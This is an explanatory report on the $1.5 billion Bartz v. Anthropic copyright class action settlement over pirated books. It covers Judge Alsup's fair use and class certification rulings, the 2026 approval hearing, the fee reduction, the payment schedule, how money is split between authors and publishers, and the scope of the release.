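# Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors: the May 2026 approval hearing and its outcome

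## The lawsuit and how a class action is settled

On May 14, 2026, U.S. District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín held a hearing in San Francisco on whether to approve a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and authors and publishers, covering some 480,000 books. She did not approve it that day. In *US judge considers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of authors' lawsuit*, Brittain (2026) reported for Reuters that the judge asked the lawyers for more detail on several points, including their fees and extra payments to the authors who had brought the case. On July 20 she approved the settlement and cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million requested to $101.6 million.

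The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2024. They sued Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, over its use of books. Developers train the language model behind a chatbot on very large amounts of text, and Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated books. The settlement concerns downloads from two of them, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It does not cover the millions of books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

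The authors at first challenged the use of copyrighted books to train AI in general, according to Wolters Kluwer's explainer *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. By the time of the settlement, the dispute had narrowed to the pirated copies. Anthropic denied the allegations, according to *Authors, Publishers, and Copyright Owners May Benefit* (2025), a press release from the settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided what Anthropic owed.

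### Why a judge must approve

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group with the same kind of claim. The court appoints some of the plaintiffs as class representatives (the press usually calls them "lead plaintiffs") and appoints law firms as class counsel. In this case, the representatives are Graeber and two companies, Andrea Bartz, Inc. and Johnson's MJ + KJ, Inc. Class counsel are Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. Everyone else within the court's definition of the group is a class member. Class members do not have to hire a lawyer or even know that the case exists. The result still binds them unless they opt out, which means leaving the settlement and keeping the right to sue on their own.

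The main argument for this arrangement is that a suit over one pirated book would probably cost more in legal fees than it could win, so most authors would never bring one. Thousands of such claims together are worth enough for a law firm to take the case. The firm pays for the experts, the document review and years of lawyers' time, and recovers that money only if the class wins or settles. Wolters Kluwer describes these firms, more than the named plaintiffs, as the driving force behind most American class actions.

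A drawback of class actions is that a handful of people can sign away the claims of hundreds of thousands. In an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides can usually settle without a judge approving the terms, because everyone who gives up a claim has agreed to do so. Almost nobody who gives up a claim in a class action took part in the negotiations, so Rule 23 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019), which governs class actions in federal court, allows a judge to approve a settlement that would bind class members only after holding a hearing and finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Veldman writes in the *California Law Review* that outside class actions, the rules do not require a judge to make factual findings about whether a settlement is adequate.

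The class in *Bartz* consists of all legal and beneficial owners of the exclusive right to reproduce a book on the Works List, which contains the 482,460 titles the settlement covers. The legal owner is whoever holds the right, often a publisher. A beneficial owner is typically an author who signed the right over in exchange for royalties. Several class members can therefore have a claim to the same book, and they share the settlement payment for it.

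### The stages, from certification to payment

A lawsuit becomes a class action when a judge certifies it. Under Rule 23(a), as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the group must be too large for everyone to join the suit individually, its members must share questions of law or fact, the representatives' claims must be typical of the rest, and the representatives must protect the group's interests adequately. If the suit is mainly about money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Judge William Alsup, who had the case before Martínez-Olguín, certified a class in July 2025, which exposed Anthropic to claims over hundreds of thousands of books. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification, but the parties settled while that request was still pending.

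Once the parties sign an agreement, they take it to the judge for preliminary approval. The judge decides only whether she will *likely* be able to approve the deal later. If so, she orders notice to the class. Preliminary approval does not end anyone's claim, but it begins the limited period in which class members can make their choices.

The notice has to reach, individually, every class member whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort, and it has to explain the deal in plain language. The settlement administrator, here JND Legal Administration, sends it out and later processes the claims and pays the money. A class member who receives the notice can do one of four things:

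- File a claim, and receive a share of the money if the judge approves.
- Opt out. This is the only choice that preserves the right to sue Anthropic over the same conduct, and it forfeits any payment.
- Object, which means asking the judge to reject or change the settlement. Objectors remain in the class. They can file a claim as well, and the result binds them if they lose.
- Do nothing. Someone who does nothing gives up the claim all the same, without asking for any money in return.

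A class member can opt out of a settlement or object to it, but not both, because someone who has left the class has no legal standing to object. People whose books were not on the Works List also lacked standing in *Bartz*, and many of the complaints came from them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the final tallies. By mid-April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3 percent. The administrator had received 350 valid, timely opt-outs covering 1,802 books, and the court had received 54 objections or comments. Martínez-Olguín read those numbers as overwhelming support. They may overstate it, since an author who dislikes the deal but does not want to sue alone also has good reason to file a claim.

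At the hearing that follows, the lawyers defend the settlement and objectors may speak. The judge can then approve or reject the settlement, but she cannot impose different terms on the parties. The *Bartz* agreement, however, left the lawyers' fee to the court and only capped class counsel's request at 25 percent of the fund. Martínez-Olguín could therefore cut the fee by almost half without changing the deal between Anthropic and the class.

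Final approval turns the agreement into a judgment. Once the agreement's remaining conditions are met, the release, in which class members give up specified legal claims, takes effect and the case ends for good. Anyone entitled to appeal has 30 days to do so. Authors Alliance estimated in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that money would go out in a little over a month if nobody appealed. But several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the first payments reached authors only in late November.

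### Lawyers and class members after the deal

Until there is a settlement, class counsel and the class broadly share the goal of getting as much money from the defendant as possible. Once a fund exists, their interests conflict over how to divide it. Lawyers' fees and other costs come out of the same $1.5 billion plus interest that pays rightsholders, so higher fees leave less for the class.

Class counsel requested $187.5 million, or about $389 for each of the 482,460 listed books. They received $101.6 million, or about $211 a book. The difference of about $178 a book stays with the class.

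The others involved in the settlement have little reason to fight over that difference. Anthropic could challenge the fee request under the agreement, but it had nothing to gain because none of the fund returns to it, whatever the lawyers receive. An author with one listed book, who may split the proceeds with a publisher, would spend far more on a lawyer than they would gain from a lower fee. The class representatives can object, but they depend on class counsel's advice and have usually asked for an extra payment from the fund themselves. Scrutiny of the fee is therefore left to the judge and the occasional objector.

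A subtler conflict arises before any fund exists, because a quick, safe settlement can look better to the lawyers than to their clients. With a 12.5 percent fee, lawyers who hold out for another $100 million and get it receive $12.5 million, but they bear the whole cost of the additional work and may get nothing if they lose at trial. This is one reason judges look for signs that counsel accepted less money for the class in exchange for an easy fee. Martínez-Olguín found no sign of fraud or collusion in this case.

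A large fee can still be proper. Class counsel worked with no assurance of payment on a legal theory that no court had tested at trial, and if fees are too low, firms will not take the next such case. Martínez-Olguín made a similar point when she overruled the objections to fees, noting that such suits vindicate claims that would otherwise go unaddressed. It is harder to decide how large a fee is enough to reward the risk, and the fee reduces what is left for class members, most of whom never chose these lawyers.

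The same arithmetic applies to the service awards, which are extra payments to class representatives, and to the cost reserve, which is money held back for the future expenses of running the settlement. In May, the judge wanted more information on both, among other items.

### Registration, fair use and statutory damages

An author owns the copyright in a book from the moment of writing it, but American law reserves some remedies for works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office. To be in the *Bartz* class, a book had to be registered within five years of its first publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The five-year condition spares the class from proving ownership book by book, because courts presume that the facts in such an early certificate are correct. Authors outside the United States register less often, since they do not need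 to do so for basic protection.

Fair use is the main defense in cases like this one. It permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

A trial over how much Anthropic owed for the piracy was still due to start in December 2025. A copyright owner who wins can ask for actual losses plus the infringer's related profits, or can choose statutory damages (Sprigman 2024). The Copyright Act fixes statutory damages in advance as a sum per infringed work, and the owner need not prove any loss. This suits a class action, because working out the lost sales on 482,460 separate books would be nearly impossible.

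The ranges come from section 504 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025). The last column multiplies each figure by the number of books on the Works List.

| Kind of infringement | Who must prove it | Amount per work | Whole Works List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, lowest award | The infringer, who had no reason to suspect infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary, lowest award | No special finding needed | $750 | $362 million |
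| Ordinary, highest award | No special finding needed | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Willful, highest award | The copyright owner | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The $200 figure probably didn't help Anthropic much. According to the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, an infringer cannot claim innocence about a work that carries a proper copyright notice, and most published books carry one. Damages could therefore realistically have been anywhere from $750 to $150,000 per book, and within each range the Act requires only a sum that the court "considers just". Brittain wrote of potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that would require far more books than are on the final list. Even $72 billion in potential damages explains much of why Anthropic settled after winning on training. The $1.5 billion settlement is about $3,100 per listed book before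 deductions, near the bottom of the ordinary range.

### Timeline

- August 2024: Bartz, Graeber and Johnson sue Anthropic.
- June 2025: Alsup rules on fair use.
- July 2025: Alsup certifies the class.
- August 2025: The parties sign the outline of a settlement.
- September 25, 2025: Alsup grants preliminary approval. He later retires, and the case passes to Martínez-Olguín.
- February 9, 2026: Deadline for opting out or objecting, after extensions.
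- March 19, 2026: Class counsel file their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), with a hearing date of April 23. The court later moves the hearing to May 14.
- March 30, 2026: Deadline for claims.
- May 14, 2026: Martínez-Olguín holds the hearing and asks for more information.
- July 20, 2026: She grants final approval and reduces the fees.
- August 19, 2026: The 30-day period for appeals ends.
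- October 23, 2026: Class counsel and Anthropic tell the court when they expect the first payments to go out, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares start trading on the Nasdaq, which gives the company 30 days to make its last deposit into the fund.
- Week of November 23, 2026: The first payments go out, at about 70 percent of each award.
- About December 19, 2026: Anthropic's last deposit, $450 million plus interest, falls due.

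## Judge Alsup's handling of the case before he left the bench

Alsup presided over the case until the end of 2025, and much of what Martínez-Olguín approved in July 2026 was his work or a response to it. His June 2025 ruling on fair use left the authors with little beyond a piracy claim. Less than a month later, he allowed the named plaintiffs to pursue that claim on behalf of everyone who owned rights in a very large number of books. Anthropic agreed to settle within six weeks of the second ruling.

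### The fair use ruling

Anthropic asked for summary judgment on fair use, meaning a ruling without a trial, before Alsup had decided whether the case could go forward as a class action. Fair use is a defense, so Anthropic had to prove it, and Alsup had to resolve any factual doubts in the authors' favor. The authors did not ask for summary judgment themselves, so the worst immediate result for Anthropic was a trial.

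Alsup set out the facts and his reasoning in his *Order on Fair Use*, dated June 23, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Early in 2021, the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen that June and at least two million from PiLiMi in July 2022. It could have bought books, but it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later became wary of training on pirated copies, and in 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. His team bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

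Both kinds of copies went into a central "research library" that Anthropic planned to keep forever. Engineers then copied selections from it to train particular models.

Anthropic argued that all this copying served a single use, training, and that the earlier steps were fair because training was. The authors said that there were at least two uses, building a library and training models on parts of it. Alsup agreed with the authors, and most of the ruling follows from that choice. He put each use separately through the four factors that the Copyright Act lists for fair use:

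| Factor | Training on books | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Nature of the copyrighted work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market for the work | Favors fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Summary judgment denied |

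Alsup found that training the models on the books was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books' original one. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word. This did not change his conclusion, because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users infringing text, and Anthropic ran filtering software to prevent it. He compared the models to a person who reads widely, remembers a lot and then writes something new. He considered it reasonable to copy whole books because training takes billions of words.

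The authors claimed two kinds of harm to their market. One was a flood of competing books written with AI. Alsup compared this claim to complaining that schools teach children to write well. The other was lost income from licensing books for training. He assumed that a licensing market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it.

This is the part of the ruling that rightsholders dislike most. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup glossed over market harm and misread *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on when a new use counts as transformative. The licensing point seems to depend heavily on the first factor. If owners have no right to control training, they lose nothing the law protects when nobody pays them for it. A judge who found the comparison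 with human readers less convincing could easily have decided the licensing question the other way.

Anthropic wanted Alsup to approve its scanning of purchased books as a step toward training, but he approved it on a narrower ground. Anthropic had bought each print copy and was entitled to keep it. Each scan replaced the paper copy, so the number of copies stayed the same. Scanning also saved space and made the text searchable, and there was no evidence that any scan had left the company. Alsup assumed that the authors could have charged more for digital copies, but said that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

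Anthropic trained on only some of the pirated books but kept them all, including those it had decided never to train on again. Alsup took this as evidence that building the library was a separate use from training. He found that this use was not transformative and that each pirated copy displaced a sale. He relied partly on a concession by Anthropic's lawyer, who had told him at the hearing, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

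Anthropic also argued that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, for example by borrowing them from a library, as Google had for its scanning project, or by buying used copies. Alsup answered that Anthropic had done neither when it downloaded the books. Its later purchases of the same titles could reduce the damages but would not undo the infringement.

In one passage, Alsup doubted that anyone could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was for sale, even to train a model and delete the copy at once. But he wrote that he did not need to decide the case on that rule. The holding is therefore narrower than "piracy is never fair use", and a company that had trained on every pirated book and then deleted them all would have had a somewhat better argument.

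It is less clear how much of the piracy claim the authors had already won. Formally, Alsup only refused to rule for Anthropic and ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. In July he wrote that Anthropic "is liable for all pirated copies". When Anthropic objected, he replied in August that it could still prove its defense at trial. In October he described the downloading as not fair use, "at least not on the summary judgment record". The August and October statements better match the stage the case had reached, since no jury had found any facts.

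The authors' legal theory could also have been challenged on appeal. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as an integral part of training, which he held to be fair use. Wolters Kluwer contrasts the two rulings, which involved very similar facts. The Ninth Circuit could have adopted either approach.

### From six books to hundreds of thousands

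Before certification, the case concerned only the named authors' works. Anthropic had pirated six of their books, so statutory damages, capped at $150,000 per book, could not have exceeded $900,000.

The plaintiffs asked Alsup to certify one class for pirated books, covering either Books3 or LibGen and PiLiMi together, and another for scanned books. In his July 17 *Order on Class Certification* (2025), he certified only the LibGen and PiLiMi class. He rejected the scanned-books class mainly because he had just held that buying, scanning and training were lawful.

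Books3 failed for a more practical reason. Nobody had shown a reliable way to work out what was in it. Its files came with little more than a filename, and some names were as uninformative as "math". Another 1,284 files were empty, and about 3,750 held only part of a book. By contrast, Anthropic had downloaded catalogs for LibGen and PiLiMi that listed titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published books. The catalogs also listed a hash for each file, a short code computed from its contents that can be used to check whether two files are identical.

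Alsup also changed who was in the class. Wolters Kluwer, citing Authors Alliance, notes that nobody had asked for the exact definition he adopted, which included publishers, estates and other holders of the reproduction right as well as authors. He reasoned that a judgment should bind everyone with a stake in a given book, so that Anthropic would pay only once for each. Bartz and Johnson could not personally serve as class representatives because both had transferred their rights to the companies they used to market their work.

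Anthropic's main objections were that the plaintiffs could not reliably identify the books, and that deciding who owned each one would take a huge number of individual inquiries. On the first point, its expert had reviewed 13,733 user complaints about LibGen's records. Alsup calculated that this number of complaints across five million files suggested an error rate of under one percent. The expert would not say whether the true rate was higher, and he had found no partial books among the LibGen files.

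Alsup's answer on ownership was weaker. He predicted, from fifty years of experience, that disputes would be rare because authors and publishers do business together and would work things out. A judge or jury would decide any remaining disputes, and Alsup could decertify the class if there were too many to manage. Authors Alliance criticized the ruling for glossing over copyright ownership questions that have troubled authors, librarians and publishers for decades. Alsup later acknowledged that ownership challenges could lead to decertification, though he thought it unlikely.

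Anthropic then argued that the potential damages would be "ruinous". It calculated them at $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion. Alsup replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a defendant's enormous liability was not a permissible reason to deny certification. He reasoned that a contrary rule would give more protection to companies that copied more.

The $750 billion figure was never realistic, because the class covered only books with an identifying number and a timely copyright registration, and many files were duplicates. Nobody had a final count in July, and Alsup made certification conditional on the plaintiffs filing a complete list by September 1. The maximum for the eventual Works List was about $72 billion, still roughly 80,000 times what the named plaintiffs could have won alone.

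### The trial date and the attempt to appeal

Alsup had set the trial for December 1, 2025. A party can usually appeal only once a case is over, so Anthropic sought permission for an early appeal of the ruling on the pirated library. It also petitioned the Ninth Circuit under Rule 23(f), which gives an appeals court the option to review a class certification immediately. A party has 14 days to petition, and the petition does not pause the case unless one of the courts orders a stay.

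In the petition, Anthropic called the certification "rushed" and said it placed "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Law360 reported that the company also argued that Alsup had improperly decided part of its fair use defense while certifying the class. Anthropic described its position as a "death knell" situation, a legal term for cases where certification alone effectively ends the case because the defendant cannot risk a trial.

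The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) asked the Ninth Circuit to hear from five organizations that backed Anthropic's petition. They included two library associations and Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely.

Anthropic also asked Alsup to halt the case while the Ninth Circuit considered the petition. He refused on August 11, in the *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), for several reasons:

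- An appeals court should have a full trial record. Anthropic still had not said which pirated books it had used for training, and for all Alsup knew, it had never trained on most of them.
- Anthropic's preferred rule would let a company pirate any number of books and keep them indefinitely, provided that it used some part of the collection to train a model.
- The prediction of ruin assumed that Anthropic would lose at every stage and then have to post an unaffordable bond in order to appeal. If it did lose big, Alsup wrote, it would be "because what it did wrong was also big".
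- By Anthropic's own account of the Ninth Circuit's usual pace, that court could finish its review before the trial.

Anthropic had also suggested that Alsup was hurrying so that he could retire. He confirmed that he hoped to take inactive status around the end of the year, but pointed out that he had set the trial date at the first scheduling conference and had never moved it.

Two days later, Anthropic filed an emergency motion in the Ninth Circuit. It argued that notifying as many as seven million potential class members would irreparably harm its reputation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025). Anthropic wanted a ruling by September 2, the day after the plaintiffs' list of books was due, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic files emergency motion asking 9th Circuit to stay Bartz lawsuit* (2025).

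On August 25, the parties signed a term sheet outlining the settlement. They had already fully briefed the Rule 23(f) petition, which was still pending.

This sequence is consistent both with Anthropic's argument that certification forces defendants to settle regardless of the merits and with Anthropic having a weak defense on the piracy claim three months before trial. Both were probably true to some degree. The class also had reasons to settle, because a successful appeal could have broken it up.

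### The September 2025 hearings

The parties signed the full agreement on September 5 and asked Alsup for preliminary approval. Just before the first hearing, he issued an order expressing disappointment that the lawyers had left "important questions to be answered in the future" (quoted in Harness IP's *Judge Opposes Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Anthropic Settlement*).

At the hearing on Monday, September 8, Judge Alsup declined to approve the deal. ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement* describes this as a denial "without prejudice", meaning the parties could fix the problems and ask again. He mainly wanted an explanation of how the lawyers would notify every class member and clearer rules on how authors and publishers would split the money, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement*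 (2025).

Over the next two and a half weeks, the lawyers answered dozens of written questions from him and revised the plan. The main changes and commitments were these:

- **The list of books.** The parties filed the Works List and agreed that only books on it would count. At Alsup's suggestion, they also stipulated that every listed book met the requirements on registration, publication and downloading. Claimants then had to prove only that they owned the relevant rights.
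- **The split between authors and publishers.** The claim form offered an even split as an option for most books but did not impose it. Textbook contracts often divide money differently, so the form had no ready-made even split for them. Any claimant could argue for another division.
- **Notice.** The lawyers planned a large advertising campaign as well as direct mail. The long version of the notice now included the full text of the release and clearer instructions for opting out.
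- **The timing of fees.** At the first hearing, class counsel had committed to collecting their fee in step with payments to class members, instead of in step with Anthropic's payments into the fund.

Alsup granted preliminary approval at the second hearing, on Thursday, September 25. He called the settlement "fair" but warned that the claims process could become complicated because so many people were involved. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reported that he said the lawyers would need to be "excellent" to manage it and that he thought they could.

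The court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), issued on October 17, explains the decision Alsup had made in September. He found that the plaintiffs had a strong case on the downloading but could still lose at trial or on appeal. The lawyers had taken tens of depositions and exchanged hundreds of thousands of pages, so both sides knew what they were giving up.

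He saw no sign of collusion, partly because Anthropic would get no money back unless the whole settlement collapsed.

Alsup noted as a possible weakness that all three class representatives were authors or authors' companies, and none was a publisher. He thought the authors had so far argued for everyone's interests, and expected any problem to surface through claims and objections. He also ordered further edits to the notice, including to passages that still promised class members a "guarantee" of payment and one that could have discouraged them from contacting the court.

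### A new judge and an inherited record

Alsup then took inactive status and stopped hearing cases. Authors Alliance reported that the court reassigned his remaining cases at random and that *Bartz* went to Martínez-Olguín. Before leaving, he had also issued orders against opt-out advertising and a December 23 memorandum opposing any fee for three law firms the court had not appointed.

Martínez-Olguín therefore had to decide on final approval of a settlement whose negotiation and early revisions she had not supervised. In her July 2026 order, she quoted Alsup's October opinion on most of the major points:

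- The notice plan gave class members all the notice they were due.
- The parties had negotiated at arm's length.
- Success at trial was not assured, and a loss would leave the class with nothing.
- Each side was "reasonably well informed" when it signed the term sheet.
- An award of about $3,000 per book, before costs and fees, was four times the statutory minimum for ordinary infringement.
- The class had "excellent counsel" who considered the deal fair.
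- The release covered Anthropic's past copying but not Claude's outputs or anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025.
- The settlement avoided a long and expensive trial and the appeals that would follow.

She also quoted his class certification order on class counsel's experience and on the reasons for limiting the class to registered books with an identifying number.

Some of these quotations are weaker support than they appear, because Alsup was ruling at the preliminary stage and phrased several findings as predictions. For instance, he wrote that the settlement "will likely be found to lack collusion", and Martínez-Olguín cited that sentence in finding that there was none. She also had evidence that he lacked, including the claims rate, the number of opt-outs and the objections. His assessment of the trial risk needed less updating, since he knew the evidence well and the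 risk depended on the circumstances in August 2025.

She was less willing to follow his early view of the fee. She quoted his statement that class counsel "will not get an unfair share", which he had based partly on the 25 percent cap, but later in the same order she found that even 12.5 percent would be a windfall. She also wrote that fee payments would track Anthropic's payments into the fund, but in the passage she cited, Alsup recorded counsel's promise to be paid in step with payments to the class.

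## What the settlement pays and what Anthropic gets in return

Alsup's questions in September 2025 led to changes in the notice, the claims process and the list of books, but not in the basic exchange set out in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest and destroys the pirated files. In return, class members give up their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books up to August 25, 2025. Neither side concedes that the other was right about the law.

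### The fund

The fund is non-reversionary, so unclaimed money does not go back to Anthropic. Without this term, a defendant can end up paying much less than the announced figure, which gives it a reason to want the claims process to be difficult. In *Bartz*, the administrator must redistribute leftover money, such as the value of uncashed checks, among the class members who did receive their payments. If another round would cost more than it distributed, the money goes to an outside recipient, usually a charity, which the plaintiffs propose and Anthropic and the court must agree to.

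Anthropic could have withdrawn from the settlement and recovered its money, less expenses, if owners had opted out too many books. The public copy of the agreement omits the threshold.

The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 books, and Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each book beyond that. The final Works List has 482,460, so the clause never applied. Class counsel argued in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* that the list must be fairly complete, because Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more books for free and did not. This is reasonable evidence, since each added book would have protected Anthropic from another claim, though Anthropic had only about a month to check the draft list.

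### The four payments

| Payment | Amount | Latest date under the agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 million | Five business days after preliminary approval | Paid in 2025 |
| Second | $300 million | Five business days after final approval | Paid in July 2026 |
| Third | $450 million plus interest | September 25, 2026 | Paid on August 19, 2026 |
| Fourth | $450 million plus interest | September 25, 2027 | Now due by December 20, 2026 |

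The last two payments fall due early if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion in a sale of preferred stock or at least $10 billion in an initial public offering. Anthropic had already completed a qualifying stock sale when Martínez-Olguín granted final approval, so it owed the third payment 30 days later. Class counsel's *Status Report* (2026) confirms that it paid on that day.

Only an event after the third payment could bring forward the fourth and last one. A $65 billion funding round in May 2026 therefore did not count, but the public offering in November did. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed at $83 a share. The underwriters bought 147 million additional shares from the company, and these alone came to about $12.2 billion, more than the agreement requires. The last payment is now due about nine months before the original deadline.

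Both $450 million payments earn interest from the date of preliminary approval at the rate on three-month U.S. Treasury bills. In effect, the class lent Anthropic $900 million at the government's borrowing rate, which is lower than a private company would normally pay. Class members also bore the risk that Anthropic would run out of money before it finished paying.

The agreement limits that risk somewhat. Anthropic must keep to the payment schedule even while appeals are pending. If it misses a payment, it has 30 days to catch up before it is charged a penalty rate nine percentage points above the Treasury bill rate. After 90 days, everything it still owes falls due at once.

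By early September 2026, the escrow account held about $1.075 billion. This was about $25 million more than the first three payments without interest.

### The share for each book

Under the *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025), the administrator subtracts fees, expenses, service awards and the cost reserve from the $1.5 billion, then divides the rest by the number of books for which somebody has filed a valid claim. Unclaimed books get no share, so a lower claims rate means more money for each claimed book. The "about $3,000" per book in most descriptions of the settlement comes from dividing the full $1.5 billion by all 482,460 books on the Works List, which gives $3,109.

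Owners had claimed 264,809 books by March 19, 2026, eleven days before the deadline. The final count in the status report was 449,731.

| Books sharing the fund | Share per book before deductions and interest |
|---|---|
| 482,460 (the whole Works List) | $3,109 |
| 449,731 (the final count of claimed books) | $3,335 |
| 264,809 (if claims had stopped on March 19) | $5,664 |

The court approved about $122 million in deductions, which leaves about $3,063 for each claimed book, plus interest. The unclaimed books offset most of the legal and administrative costs, so claimants receive close to the headline figure.

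Every claimed book gets the same amount. A bestseller earns its owners no more than an academic monograph that sold a few hundred copies.

### Dividing a book's share between author and publisher

Some books have only one owner, who keeps the whole payment. Examples on the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, include self-published authors who never signed their rights over and authors whose rights have reverted from the publisher. A publisher can also be the sole owner, for instance if it commissioned the book as a work for hire and owes no royalties.

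Most of the difficulty concerns books in which both an author and a publisher have an interest. For trade and university press books, the default is an even split, about $1,530 each before interest. Class counsel described an even split as the norm in contracts for these books, but Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs made it optional because they could not review every contract.

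For education works, which have no default, each claimant has to state in good faith what percentage is right.

The plan also protects co-owners who never file a claim. If either the author or the publisher claims a book, the administrator also sends the other their share, provided it has identified them as an owner. A class member who does nothing therefore loses the money only if no co-owner claims the book or the administrator does not know who that class member is.

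When claimants disagree, the administrator first tries to help them settle it. If that fails, the dispute goes to a special master, a neutral person the court appoints for a particular task. The court chose Theodore Cheng, whose fees come out of the settlement fund. He sees the publishing contracts in confidence, and nobody can appeal his decisions.

Two objectors complained that this process gave no role to authors' agents and that Cheng would favor publishers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overruled them in its final approval order, noting that it had reviewed his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest before appointing him. The lack of an appeal is probably the more serious drawback. Barring appeals makes sense for disputes over about $3,000, since a court case would cost far more, but it leaves an author with no remedy if the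 special master misreads a contract. A publisher or author with many listed books under the same kind of contract also has more at stake.

### What class members give up

The release covers Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning, retention and use of the listed books, including their use to train and develop AI models. Torrenting is a way of sharing files in which people often upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it, and the release covers those uploads too. It also covers claims that class members did not know they had.

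The owners of listed books give up more than the piracy claim that was going to trial. If Anthropic bought and scanned a print copy of a listed book, the owners also give up any claim over that copy, without extra payment. An author who thinks Alsup was wrong about fair use can no longer sue Anthropic for training on a listed book before the cutoff date.

Martínez-Olguín quoted Alsup's reading of the release, under which class members give up all claims "broadly related to past AI inputs". Class counsel's March 2026 motion describes the release more narrowly, as covering only claims that arise from past torrenting, but the agreement's wording does not support that description.

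They keep their claims over:

- **Outputs.** Class members can still sue if Claude produces text that infringes their copyright, whether it did so before or after the settlement.
- **Later conduct.** The release does not cover anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025, the day the parties signed the term sheet.
- **Unlisted books.** An author with one book on the Works List and three others off it gives up claims only for the listed one. Alsup explained in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, his October 2025 opinion, that without a definitive list, later courts might not be able to tell which claims the settlement had ended.
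- **Other companies.** The release protects Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff and representatives. Authors can still sue other AI developers over the same books.

One objector thought the release was too narrow because it covered only Anthropic's past conduct. Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release is better for the class.

It is less clear how the cutoff date applies to a model that Anthropic trained before August 2025 and kept selling afterwards. The release covers the training, but an author could argue that the later sales were new conduct. The author would probably have to show that the model contains a copy of the book or reproduces its text for users.

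Under the agreement, the release does not give Anthropic a license to torrent, scan or train on any copyrighted work in the future, or to create infringing outputs. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) also told authors that they kept all their rights in books not on the list. If Anthropic trains a new model on a listed book, it needs the owner's permission or a successful fair use defense. Alsup's ruling would help with that defense, but other judges do not have to follow it.

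### Destroying the pirated files

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies made from them. It had 30 days from the final judgment, or until August 19, 2026, to do this, and then had to certify the deletion in writing to class counsel. The clause does not provide for outside inspection.

There are two exceptions. Anthropic may keep its scans of print books and any copies made from those scans, even when the same title is on the Works List. It must also keep any files covered by a court order or another legal duty to preserve them. Companies usually have to preserve potential evidence for pending lawsuits, so Anthropic could lawfully keep some of the pirated files well after the deadline.

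The Authors Guild, a professional organization for writers, tells its members that the agreement requires Anthropic "to destroy all copies in its possession". This is too broad, because the duty doesn't cover Anthropic's book scans. It also doesn't cover Books3, which Alsup had excluded from the class.

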